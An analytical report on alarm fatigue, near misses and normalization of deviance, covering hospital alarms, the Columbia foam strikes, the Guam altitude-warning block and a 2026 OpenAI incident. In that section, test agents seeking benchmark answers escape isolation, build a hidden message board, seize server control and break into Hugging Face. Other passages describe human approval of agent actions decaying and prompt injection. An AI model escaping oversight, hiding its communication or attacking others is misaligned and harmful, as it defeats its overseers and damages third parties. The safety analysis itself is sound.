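Separating responses to real alarms from responses to all alarms resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose two nurses each receive 1,000 alarms, of which ten are real, and each answers 100. The first answers all ten real alarms and 90 false ones, while the second chooses at random. Both have a response rate of 10 per cent, but the second nurse misses, on average, nine of the ten real alarms.

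*Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care nursing* (2025) cites several studies in which more than 60 per cent of alarms received no timely response. Where 87 to 99 per cent of alarms are non-actionable, a 60 per cent non-response rate is compatible with either answering every alarm that matters or missing most of them.

Controllers and nurses probably respond differently because they have different information beyond the alarm itself. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so they often already know what an alert is about. The nurses whom Bonafide and colleagues filmed received a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor", but they knew their patients. In the later study at the same hospital, nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and responded faster if they had answered that patient's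 alarms before.

Such knowledge has limits. Wickens and colleagues found that when the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts, even though these were the cases where they most needed its help. The reassuring average for air traffic control may therefore hide a risk in unusual cases. The same could happen to an analyst who recognises familiar attacks easily but has no independent way to recognise a new one.

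People who have learned that an alarm is usually false will ignore it even when fully rested, so shorter shifts won't help much. Fatigue, though, may lead people to neglect even an alarm they know to be reliable. Either distrust or fatigue could explain why the Philadelphia nurses responded a little more slowly with each hour of a shift, since a longer shift brings more false alarms as well as more work.

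### When a lucky escape looks like a success

A false alarm gives people accurate evidence about the alarm, but a near miss can mislead them because the danger was real even though the outcome was harmless. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they judge them to be successes. Students and NASA staff in their research rated a manager whose project had narrowly escaped failure about the same as one whose project had simply succeeded.

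Dillon and Tinsley then showed two groups of participants the same data about possible failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and was more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, which suggests that reminding people of the official odds may do little to correct the mistake.

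Feeling safer after a lucky escape can be rational. Suppose an engineer thinks a manoeuvre is equally likely to carry a 10 per cent or a 40 per cent risk of failure, an average of 25 per cent. By Bayes' rule, three safe attempts reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50 to about 23 per cent, and the average risk to about 17 per cent. People go wrong when they let safe outcomes override better evidence. If the engineer already knew from thorough testing that the risk was 40 per cent, three safe attempts should not change that estimate.

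Experienced people make the same error. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons from close calls* describes an experiment in which 142 pilots read fictional accounts of pilots who took off in doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. Participants treated close calls much like safe flights, although the pilots in the close calls needed far more luck.

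People's responses to a near miss seem to depend on how they interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin which found that people underestimate later danger when they interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur". Similarly, in hurricane experiments, people who heard about an earlier near miss were less likely to take precautions than people who heard nothing, unless the account included some vivid harm.

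Near misses can also make an alarm seem less reliable than it is. Suppose a tool raises 100 alerts, ten of them true, and a team ignores them all. If an ignored true alert leads to visible harm one time in ten, the team will see one incident. The other nine true alerts will look like false alarms because the team didn't investigate them. If the team judges alerts by what happened afterwards, it will conclude that 1 per cent were true instead of 10 per cent, which will seem to justify ignoring them.

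NASA recorded a near miss in April 1985, when a backup O-ring held after the primary ring failed. Inspectors could see from the burnt ring how close the joint had come to failing, but most monitoring tools leave no physical evidence of a near miss.

### Why experience hides rare events

People can misjudge a rare danger even when they have never had a near miss. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a set of choices between gambles. Half the students read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and pressed each as often as they liked to learn what it paid before choosing one for real money.

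One of the six problems closely resembles the decision whether to check an alert. Checking always takes a little effort, while skipping the check is usually harmless but occasionally does great damage. In the problem, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

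Only 25 students in each group faced any one problem, so the percentages for individual problems are rough. But in all six problems, the students who learned from experience chose as though they gave the rare event too little weight, and the gap between the groups averaged 36 percentage points.

Much of this is due to small samples. The students typically pressed the buttons 15 times, about seven for each button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48 per cent chance (0.9^7) of never seeing an event that happens 10 per cent of the time. Across the problems, 78 per cent of these students saw the rare event less often than expected from its true probability.

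Researchers disagree about whether people underweight rare events only because they have seen too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the bias goes beyond this sampling error. Showing reviewers accurate statistics should fix the problem if it is only missing evidence, but won't be enough if people also give too little weight to rare events they know about.

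A team can misjudge an alert even when its combined records are accurate, because each analyst sees only a small sample of the cases. Suppose 20 analysts each investigate 50 alerts, and 1 per cent of alerts are real. The team should find about ten real alerts among the 1,000. But each analyst has a 61 per cent chance of finding none, so about 12 of the 20 will never have seen one. If they discuss whether the alert is worth checking, a majority can truthfully say that it has always been false in their experience.

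Hertwig and colleagues also considered whether people give too much weight to the latest outcomes. If they do, a real emergency should make people more alert at first, but the effect could fade as uneventful alarms accumulate. Bonafide and colleagues suspected that a nurse who had just rescued a patient would answer that patient's next alarms faster, but they filmed too few emergencies to find out.

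### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents are programs that can carry out tasks such as running commands. Companies often require a person to approve an agent's actions in advance, which is called human-in-the-loop oversight. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued that this oversight soon fails because people stop paying attention. He predicted that reviewers would begin well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

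Brandwine compared these reviewers to emergency nurses who answer every alarm on their first day, then lose discipline after weeks of false alarms and eventually miss a real emergency. He called this normalization of deviance. He based his argument on this analogy and his professional experience, and gave no figures for how reviewers' decisions change over time.

The hospital evidence supports only part of the analogy, because people can apparently become more selective about alarms without neglecting the important ones. In the later Philadelphia study, nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, and all the nurses slowed down during a shift. But they still reached patients with actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and staff in the Swedish emergency departments confirmed severe alarms in seconds even when many others were sounding.

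Reviewers of AI agents may find it harder to be selective, however. A nurse can look at the patient and a controller can look at the radar, but a reviewer may see little beyond the agent's proposed command and the agent's explanation of it. The students in the alarm experiments had similarly little to go on. Ignoring an alarm also leaves it sounding, whereas an agent that needs approval usually stops and waits, so the quickest way to get the work moving again is to approve the request.

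Near misses could then reinforce the habit. Brandwine described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it. If a reviewer approves such a deletion and the database turns out to hold only test data, the task succeeds, nobody complains, and the reviewer has one more reason to approve the next deletion. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments make this plausible, but their participants judged projects rather than approving hundreds of small actions.

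The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Brandwine, though their statements concern related but different points. A Google Cloud executive described a move towards AI-led cyber defence overseen by people, Microsoft's chief executive recommended building human judgement into AI systems that improve with use, and IBM called for human accountability throughout AI development. None of these statements includes data on how reviewers' attention changes. The companies also sell AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in replacing a process that requires constant human approval.

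An approval rate would not show whether a reviewer catches harmful requests either. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent, while someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100 per cent. A reviewer who rejects ten harmless requests and approves all ten harmful ones also approves 99 per cent.

A rising approval rate is ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have learned which requests are safe. To test Brandwine's claim, researchers would need to measure the share of harmful requests that reviewers reject after handling 10, 100 and 1,000 requests. With only ten harmful requests in every thousand, ordinary work would supply too few cases to measure this reliably, unless the researchers added test requests with known correct answers.

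## How a warning is reclassified as an accepted risk

When staff reclassify a warning as less serious, the next person to see it finds that someone has already judged it. If that judgement was wrong, the organisation can repeat the mistake for years, whereas a reviewer who wrongly approves one action makes only one mistake.

### What changing a label does

The label staff give a problem often determines which of an organisation's rules apply to it. Suppose a company blocks a software release for any "critical" fault but allows 90 days to fix a "moderate" one. If an engineer changes a fault's label from "critical" to "moderate", the release can go ahead, although the software is as dangerous as before.

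| Step | When it is reasonable | How the cause can survive |
|---|---|---|
| A milder severity label | New evidence shows that the fault can do less harm than people thought | The fault no longer stops the work, so nobody hurries to fix it |
| A waiver | Someone with authority has reviewed the risk and accepted it for a limited time | Managers renew the waiver out of habit |
| "Known issue" | Engineers understand the cause and are fixing it | Staff file new reports under the old one, even when they are worse |
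| "Expected in this environment" | A test deliberately produces the activity | A real attack during the test looks the same |
| Closure on a promise of later work | Nobody runs the system until the work is done | The deadline slips while the system keeps running |

Labels can also build on each other. Suppose one team records a fault as a known issue. A year later, another team lowers its severity rating because it has caused no harm. Someone else then waives the repair because the severity is low. Everyone involved can give an honest reason for their decision, even though nobody has learned anything new about the fault.

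### Foam strikes before Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had known for more than twenty years that its tanks shed foam, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how the agency came to accept the foam loss.

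NASA's original requirements ruled out any debris from the tank that could endanger the crew or the shuttle. The shuttle's heat-shield tiles only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, and some were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said that if they had expected this, they would have struggled to clear Columbia to fly. Foam loss later showed up on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures.

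The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge near the struts that joined the shuttle to the tank. In June 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off. NASA declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant that before the next launch a named part of the agency had to solve the problem or prove that it was harmless. Managers closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the shuttle's tiles. The papers for the next flight mentioned no attempt to stop the foam from coming off.

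By the early 1990s, NASA and its contractors were treating foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, a repair job between flights. After a flight in January 1992, NASA for the first time launched the next shuttle without closing the debris anomaly. That June, a 26-inch piece of foam caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and another closed its own by saying foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". In 1993, managers began to justify closing foam anomalies by calling the debris "in-family", or within past experience.

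NASA defined an "accepted risk" as a threat that people understood, could not completely eliminate and considered unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant a condition that people understood and that posed no threat. Foam loss met neither definition, because NASA did not understand why it happened and it kept happening. The "in-family" label was looser. It could cover performance outside the design limits if it had happened before and managers had specifically approved it, so each approved violation made the next one easier to classify as in-family.

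After a shuttle flight in November 1997, inspectors found 109 marks larger than an inch, enough for NASA to call the damage "out-of-family". Engineers tried repairs over the next nine flights, and managers closed the anomaly when foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board points out that this was only the level NASA had been used to before. The original standard allowed no debris at all, but the agency had responded to a departure from its recent experience.

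NASA could have used a numerical estimate of risk instead of labels such as "accepted risk". In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failure had about a one in 1,000 chance of destroying a shuttle on any given mission, with debris responsible for 40 per cent of that risk. They also estimated that 85 per cent of the risk came from 15 per cent of the tile area. NASA praised the study but, in the Board's view, never made full use of it. The estimate was rough, but engineers could have revised it after each debris strike, which they could not do with a label. NASA also had no procedure for updating a hazard analysis when something went wrong in flight.

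### How flight STS-112 cleared the next launch

On 7 October 2002, during flight STS-112, the shuttle Atlantis lost a 12-inch piece of the same foam ramp. The foam hit a booster and left a gouge about four inches wide and three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier loss it knew of from that ramp. Managers instead gave the tank project an "action", a task to find the cause and propose a fix.

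The report on the action was due on 5 December, but NASA planned to launch the next shuttle, STS-113, on 10 November. NASA later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight, STS-107, which flew after STS-113 despite its lower number. Two crews would therefore fly before anyone had to explain the foam loss. The Board later estimated that the ramp shed foam on about 10 per cent of flights. At that rate, the chance of at least one more foam loss in two flights was about 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²).

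At the review for STS-113 on 31 October, the tank project presented its reasons for flying. It said the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong. It said workers with more than 20 years' experience had made the foam ramps, but they had also made the one that had just broken apart. It said the chance of losing foam was the same as on earlier flights, which meant the danger was as great as before.

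The project also argued that foam had never caused serious damage in 112 flights. Most of those flights provided little evidence about the danger of large pieces from the ramp, because the project knew of only three flights that had lost such pieces. Even if each loss had a one-in-four chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of three harmless losses in a row would be 42 per cent (0.75³).

NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off the same area. It used only the 61 flights since the previous known loss, which left out three earlier losses, and it assumed the right-hand ramp was equally likely to shed foam, though it had never been seen to do so. The office presumably reached its figure by dividing one loss by 122 ramps, two per flight, which gives 0.8 per cent. The Board later counted seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with usable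 pictures, including two losses that nobody had noticed at the time.

The people at the review argued about the label. NASA's head of safety questioned the project's reasoning, and the review settled on "accepted risk" over "not a safety-of-flight issue". Calling foam an accepted risk sounded more cautious because it meant admitting that foam was a threat, but it still allowed the launch.

The milder status also kept the warning out of the next review, because NASA's rules required reviewers to discuss unresolved anomalies but not unresolved actions. The review papers for Columbia's last flight did not mention the foam loss on STS-112. When foam struck Columbia, managers again treated it as a maintenance matter. Several later said that accepting the reasoning for STS-113 had been a serious mistake.

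Managers had a reason to prefer the milder status. A long delay to STS-113 would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and would have threatened NASA's plan to launch a major section of the station on 19 February 2004. Headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but the workforce reported it, and the Board found that most of the evidence supported the workforce.

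### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and went looking for the answers. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet, but they got out through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, which they had also turned into a message board.

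OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, along with a post called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report describes several times when staff or monitoring tools noticed part of what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The report gives no response |
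| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for ways into other computers | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed the failure of the Artifactory server | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and took the server offline |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
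| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The decision to close the alert on 27 June is the hardest to explain. Staff may have closed it because a port sweep can look normal during a hacking test, though OpenAI does not give their reason. But the responders had also found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, which went beyond the task. The activity continued for another week, until it overwhelmed the server late on 4 July.

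OpenAI reacted much more strongly to the alert of 5 July. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness that had given them control, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. When the company restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, it had repaired the server but had not dealt with what the agents were trying to do. By early 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and later that day they built a new message board.

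The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The alert of 19 July came from separate activity inside OpenAI's network. Staff did not connect the two until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

### Comparing the cases with Vaughan's sequence

Diane Vaughan found that NASA's decisions before the Challenger accident repeated a five-step sequence that began with a signal of danger and ended with another flight. The foam loss on STS-112 closely fits this sequence, but OpenAI's alerts fit it only partly.

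| Vaughan's step | Foam loss on STS-112 | Alert of 27 June | Alert of 5 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal of danger | Foam gouged a booster | A tool detected a port sweep | A server failed |
| Official acknowledgement | Managers assigned an "action" | Responders opened an investigation | Responders opened a security incident |
| Review of the evidence | Managers discussed it at the review for STS-113 | Responders traced the activity to a test | Responders found that agents had administrator control |
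| Official acceptance | Managers called it an "accepted risk" | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Nobody accepted it, and staff made repairs |
| The operation continues | Two more shuttles flew | The run continued | Tests resumed after the repairs |

Any organisation that investigates a false alarm and carries on will go through all five steps, so the sequence alone does not prove normalization. Normalization also requires the standard to slip, which should show in people responding less and less to similar signals.

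NASA's responses to debris strikes weakened between 1988 and 2003. In December 1988, debris struck Atlantis during launch and left 707 marks. On the second day of the flight, controllers told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. When analysts discovered the strike on Columbia on the second day of its flight in 2003, managers neither asked the crew to inspect the shuttle nor requested pictures of it in orbit. Columbia carried no robotic arm, so its crew could not have made the same inspection, but that does not explain why managers turned down pictures. By then, NASA also knew how close Atlantis had come to disaster. Atlantis had lost a tile over a thick aluminium plate, and its commander believed that without the plate, heat might have burned through.

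*History As Cause*, another chapter of the Board's report, describes both shuttle accidents as cases of normalization of deviance. The Board knew Vaughan's work and used her term, so its report is not an independent test of her theory. But NASA's own records clearly show the change in how it treated debris, regardless of the term used.

OpenAI's responses became stronger. Staff let the run continue on 27 June, shut down a server on 5 July and began stopping the whole test on 19 July. This is not the pattern expected from normalization, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's standards were rising, because the later signals were more serious. The best evidence for normalization is that people saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and the agents were able to keep using it both times. Two tolerated signals in about a month are too few to show that a standard was slipping, though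 they could have been the start of it.

### Simpler explanations for OpenAI's decisions

The best-documented explanation is that information did not reach the right people. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about it more than a week later. OpenAI does not say whether the responders had heard about the observation in May. If they had not, they could hardly have become used to it. The shuttle managers, by contrast, had known about foam for years, and some of them attended both the meeting that downgraded the STS-112 loss and the review that accepted it.

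Poor communication and normalization can occur together, because what Vaughan calls structural secrecy makes it easier for an organisation to accept a growing danger. But they need different remedies. Better reporting might have been enough if OpenAI's leaders would have stopped the tests once they heard about the message board, but not if they too would have considered it normal.

It may also have been unclear who could stop a test. OpenAI says that on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, but does not name the person who decided. The company now plans to clarify who can pause or end such activity. This is weak evidence that the old rules were vague, because organisations often promise clearer responsibilities after an incident whether or not confusion caused it.

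OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and says such behaviour does not fit neatly into existing categories of safety or security incident. Because some of this was new, staff could easily have failed to see why messages between agents mattered. Novelty explains much less well why they tolerated forbidden internet access, which would worry a security team whether a person or a program was responsible.

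Pressure to keep testing may have played a part. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times, describes two employees who warned executives months before the incident. The employees said they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during testing, according to a passage quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

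If accurate, this is good evidence of production pressure, but it does not explain the decision of 27 June. The warning concerned monitoring in general, and nothing in the account connects it with the staff on call that day. OpenAI also says that the model behind most of the break-in was an internal research model it never intended to release, although it was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release.

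Hindsight makes these signals look plainer than they were. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have led to an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes a stronger claim in its headline and says that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI's report says only that an internal team saw forbidden internet access, which does not mean that the team had found the flaw or that the company's leaders knew.

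A fair judgement also depends on how many other alerts staff were handling, which OpenAI has not published. If there were 50 a day, the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July would have been three among more than 1,100, and it would be easier to understand how someone missed a connection between them. A high volume of alerts would not excuse the decision of 27 June, because responders had already picked out that alert, investigated it and found the message board.

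OpenAI's team spotted the activity in late May, although *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) gives that observation as an example of the several chances OpenAI missed to spot it. Somebody either failed to pass the observation on or decided that it did not matter, and OpenAI's report does not make clear which.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's report doesn't include employees' reasoning. An on-call note from 27 June that agents had done the same thing in May without causing harm would be strong evidence of normalization. A note that port sweeps were part of the test would suggest a wrong label, and a note that nobody on call could stop the run would suggest unclear authority. Without such notes, poor communication is the best-supported explanation, and normalization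 is only a possibility.

### The wider claim about AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies meet all four conditions that helped normalize danger elsewhere. Companies compete with one another while the United States competes with China, so people who want to delay a release have to prove it is dangerous. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, it becomes harder to demand stricter tests for the next one. Safety researchers' concerns may never influence the people who decide on a release. AI companies also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing's employees certifying the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator before two of the aircraft crashed.

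They consider AI companies more exposed than NASA was because the companies are young and have no long-established standard to depart from. The lack of a standard could also make normalization harder to identify. NASA had a written rule against debris, so investigators could measure how far the agency had departed from it. If a company has never decided how much unauthorised behaviour it will tolerate in a test, tolerating some may show that it has no standard rather than that it has relaxed one.

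Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The incident shows that agents can escape and attack another company, but not that people had gradually come to accept such escapes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI afterwards paused some work and delayed its next model, Astra. This response doesn't establish whether escapes were being normalized, since NASA also stopped flying after Challenger and later came to accept foam loss from the shuttle's fuel tank.

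Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, made a related argument in December 2025 in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He is particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI system follows them. He argues that developers should treat a language model's output as untrustworthy and put security checks between the model and anything it can affect. Companies instead let agents take important actions, usually without trouble, and gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", and that temporary shortcuts become the new standard.

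Treating a lack of incidents as evidence of safety can be a worse mistake with an AI agent than it was at NASA. Every shuttle launch put some stress on the O-rings and the foam, so a safe flight was at least weak evidence that they could withstand it. If nobody has attacked an AI agent, its defences have not been tested. When a thousand customers use the agent for a year and no attacker tries a prompt injection, the company has learned only that attackers were not interested. They may become interested once the agent can reach bank accounts, and the year without attacks will not show whether its defences can stop them.

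In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post about Rehberger's essay, Simon Willison writes that he had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm. His worry is reasonable, but an absence of public disasters does not show that companies have become careless. Rehberger points out that vendors warn customers that AI agents might compromise their computers, yet continue to sell them. That looks like an accepted risk. To call it normalization, one would also have to show that vendors once required stronger protection, or that their checks weakened because nothing had gone wrong.

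### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Columbia and the Hugging Face break-in are well known because they ended badly. Investigators found earlier warnings in the records and interpreted them knowing what had followed. They had no reason to examine organisations that accepted similar warnings and never had an accident, so even a perfect account of every disaster could not show how dangerous reclassifying a warning as an accepted risk usually is.

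Suppose ten of 1,000 organisations have an accident, and nine of those ten had reclassified a warning beforehand. If 600 of the 1,000 reclassify warnings, 1.5 per cent of them have an accident, compared with 0.25 per cent of the others, which makes the practice look six times as dangerous. But if 900 reclassify warnings, the accident rate is 1 per cent in both groups, and the practice makes no difference. Someone who studied only the ten accidents could not tell which was the case, because nine of the ten would follow a reclassified warning either way.

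Barkett and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that the full evidence for their theory exists only after a failure, and that they have no "smoking gun" for AI companies. Safety researchers have left these companies, and the companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both facts are consistent with either learning or drift. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI field discusses its own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, and that a worrying sign in an AI system is harder to measure than a burnt O-ring.

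The review of thirty-three studies by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues (2023) covers five industries, so normalization of deviance is unlikely to be peculiar to NASA. According to its title, it is a qualitative review of how researchers have applied the idea in high-risk industries. Researchers are most likely to apply the idea where they already suspect normalization, so finding it in every industry is weak evidence of how common it is or how often it causes accidents.

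The objection is much weaker against a claim about one decision, because people can judge the reasons for a decision without knowing how it turned out. The case for launching STS-113 contained a false statement about the ramp's design and left out known foam losses. Anyone at the review on 31 October 2002 could have checked both, and the reasoning would have been just as poor if Columbia had landed safely. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge the advice of 27 June this way, because the company has not published the reasons for it.

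Barkett and colleagues also propose a test that researchers could run without waiting for a disaster. They would collect successive versions of AI companies' safety policies and record whether each change made them stricter or looser. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety findings. If they are normalizing danger, the rules should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release. But a major release often brings new safety findings with it, so the same change could appear to follow both. Published policies would also not show a decision like that of 27 June, when staff let a run continue without changing any written rule.

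## How alerts are silenced in the monitoring tool

Suppression is harder to notice than reclassification because the people watching the screen may not know that an alert is missing. But large monitoring systems need some suppression, because people can miss an important alert when the tool reports everything.

### Six ways to silence an alert

| Kind of suppression | How it works | What it hides | Who can tell that it is active |
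|---|---|---|---|
| Raised threshold | The tool alerts only at a higher reading | Slow deterioration below the new limit | Anyone who checks the limit and knows the old one |
| Time delay | The tool alerts only if a condition lasts long enough | Short events, and the start of long ones | Anyone who reads the settings |
| Exclusion list | The tool skips certain places, machines or users | Everything that happens there | Whoever maintains the list |
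| Temporary silencing | Someone mutes an alert, for example during repairs | New faults, for as long as the alert stays muted | The person who muted it, and others if the screen shows it |
| Automatic acknowledgement | The tool marks an alert as seen | The fact that nobody looked | Very few people, because the log suggests that someone responded |
| Disabled sensor | The tool receives no readings | The event and the evidence of it | Whoever disabled it, and others if the screen shows a gap |

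If a filter hides alerts but the tool still records the readings, investigators can later work out which alerts the tool would have shown. They can't do this for a disabled sensor, because it produces no readings.

A time delay makes the remaining alerts late, which is easy to overlook because they look normal when they appear. In the Kenyan newborn unit where 87 per cent of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, a 30-second delay would have silenced those alarms. It would also have made every other alarm 30 seconds late, including any for a baby who was dangerously short of oxygen.

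An exclusion can become dangerous when circumstances change. Suppose a company excludes its backup server from an alert about large file transfers, because the server copies every file each night. An attacker who takes over the server can copy every file without triggering the alert.

### Why operators need some suppression

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave operators no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. During the emergency, so many alarms went off that operators responded less effectively.

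Suppose 200 alarms arrive in ten minutes and only one matters. An operator who needs 15 seconds for each can deal with 40, so if they all look alike, the chance of reaching the important one is 20 per cent. If a filter removes 150 unimportant alarms, that chance rises to 80 per cent.

But if the filter removes 150 alarms at random, the important one has only a 25 per cent chance of surviving, and the operator's overall chance of reaching it is still 20 per cent (0.25 × 0.8). Filtering helps only if its designers know which alarms are unimportant. Industrial alarm standards now address this problem, but a filter can still depend on a faulty reading. At a plant with a valve fault like Milford Haven's, a rule that hid a filling tank's alarm whenever its outlet valve appeared open would have hidden the alarm just when operators needed it.

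### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on its approach to Guam, a US territory, and hit a hill about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people aboard. A warning system on the ground was designed to detect such a descent, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had deliberately switched off nearly all of it.

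The altitude warning system at Guam compared each aircraft's height with the minimum safe height for its position and alerted a controller if the aircraft was too low or soon would be. It covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes software developed in March 1993 that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar because controllers believed that many of the alerts were false. The system could then raise alerts only in a ring one nautical mile wide, about 3.6 per cent of the original area (1 − 54²/55²).

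According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's Technical Center had reportedly agreed to use the block until they found a better solution, but nobody had documented the agreement. FAA rules called for a brief written report whenever staff inhibited the system. The FAA could not give investigators the specific reasons for the change.

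The block took effect in February 1995, and the FAA missed three chances to remove it. In July 1995, evaluators noted that the system was inhibited but classed this as "informational", so nobody had to act on it. In April 1996, the FAA installed new software with the same block. A second evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention the block.

The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the captain's poor handling of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to check it. It also found that the FAA's block contributed. In a simulation with the original settings, the system raised a visible and audible alert 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this would have been long enough for the approach controller to pass the warning to the tower controller, and for the tower controller to pass it to the pilots.

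That conclusion assumes the approach controller would have acted on the alert. He had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over to the tower, and he missed a silent alert that a separate system displayed about six seconds before the crash. At other American sites, many controllers thought such alarms were often unfounded and not worth passing to pilots. The block removed a real chance to save the aircraft, although the crash might still have happened if the system had been left to keep raising false alarms.

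The FAA had a better option than the temporary block. Seventeen days after the crash, it restored the whole system with settings adjusted to reduce false alarms. Controllers still received nuisance alarms, but only about 18 a day, or one every 80 minutes. The crash may have sped up this work, but by then the block had been in use for two and a half years.

The FAA then used aircraft to test the warning system at 23 sites and found a blocked area at Florence, South Carolina, that it had not known about. Until then, inspections of new radars did not have to include the warning system.

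Even after these checks, an FAA representative wrongly said in September 1999 that the airport tower at Guam was receiving audible altitude alerts. The tower had the equipment but would receive an alert only if the approach centre transferred responsibility for the aircraft's data, which the centre did not do. The FAA corrected the statement on 24 October 1999, more than two years after the crash.

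### Routine alarms on the Washington Metro

When a control room receives enough routine alarms, staff can miss an important one even if nobody has suppressed anything. As with automatic acknowledgement, the system reports a fault and nobody considers what it means.

The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) investigates a crash on 22 June 2009, when a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, and emergency services took 52 to hospital. The Metro kept trains apart using track circuits, which detect trains electrically through the rails. The NTSB traced the crash to faulty circuit modules, which caused the automatic control system to stop detecting the stationary train. Ann Scott Tyson (2010) reported in the Washington Post that the system then directed the next train towards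 it at full speed.

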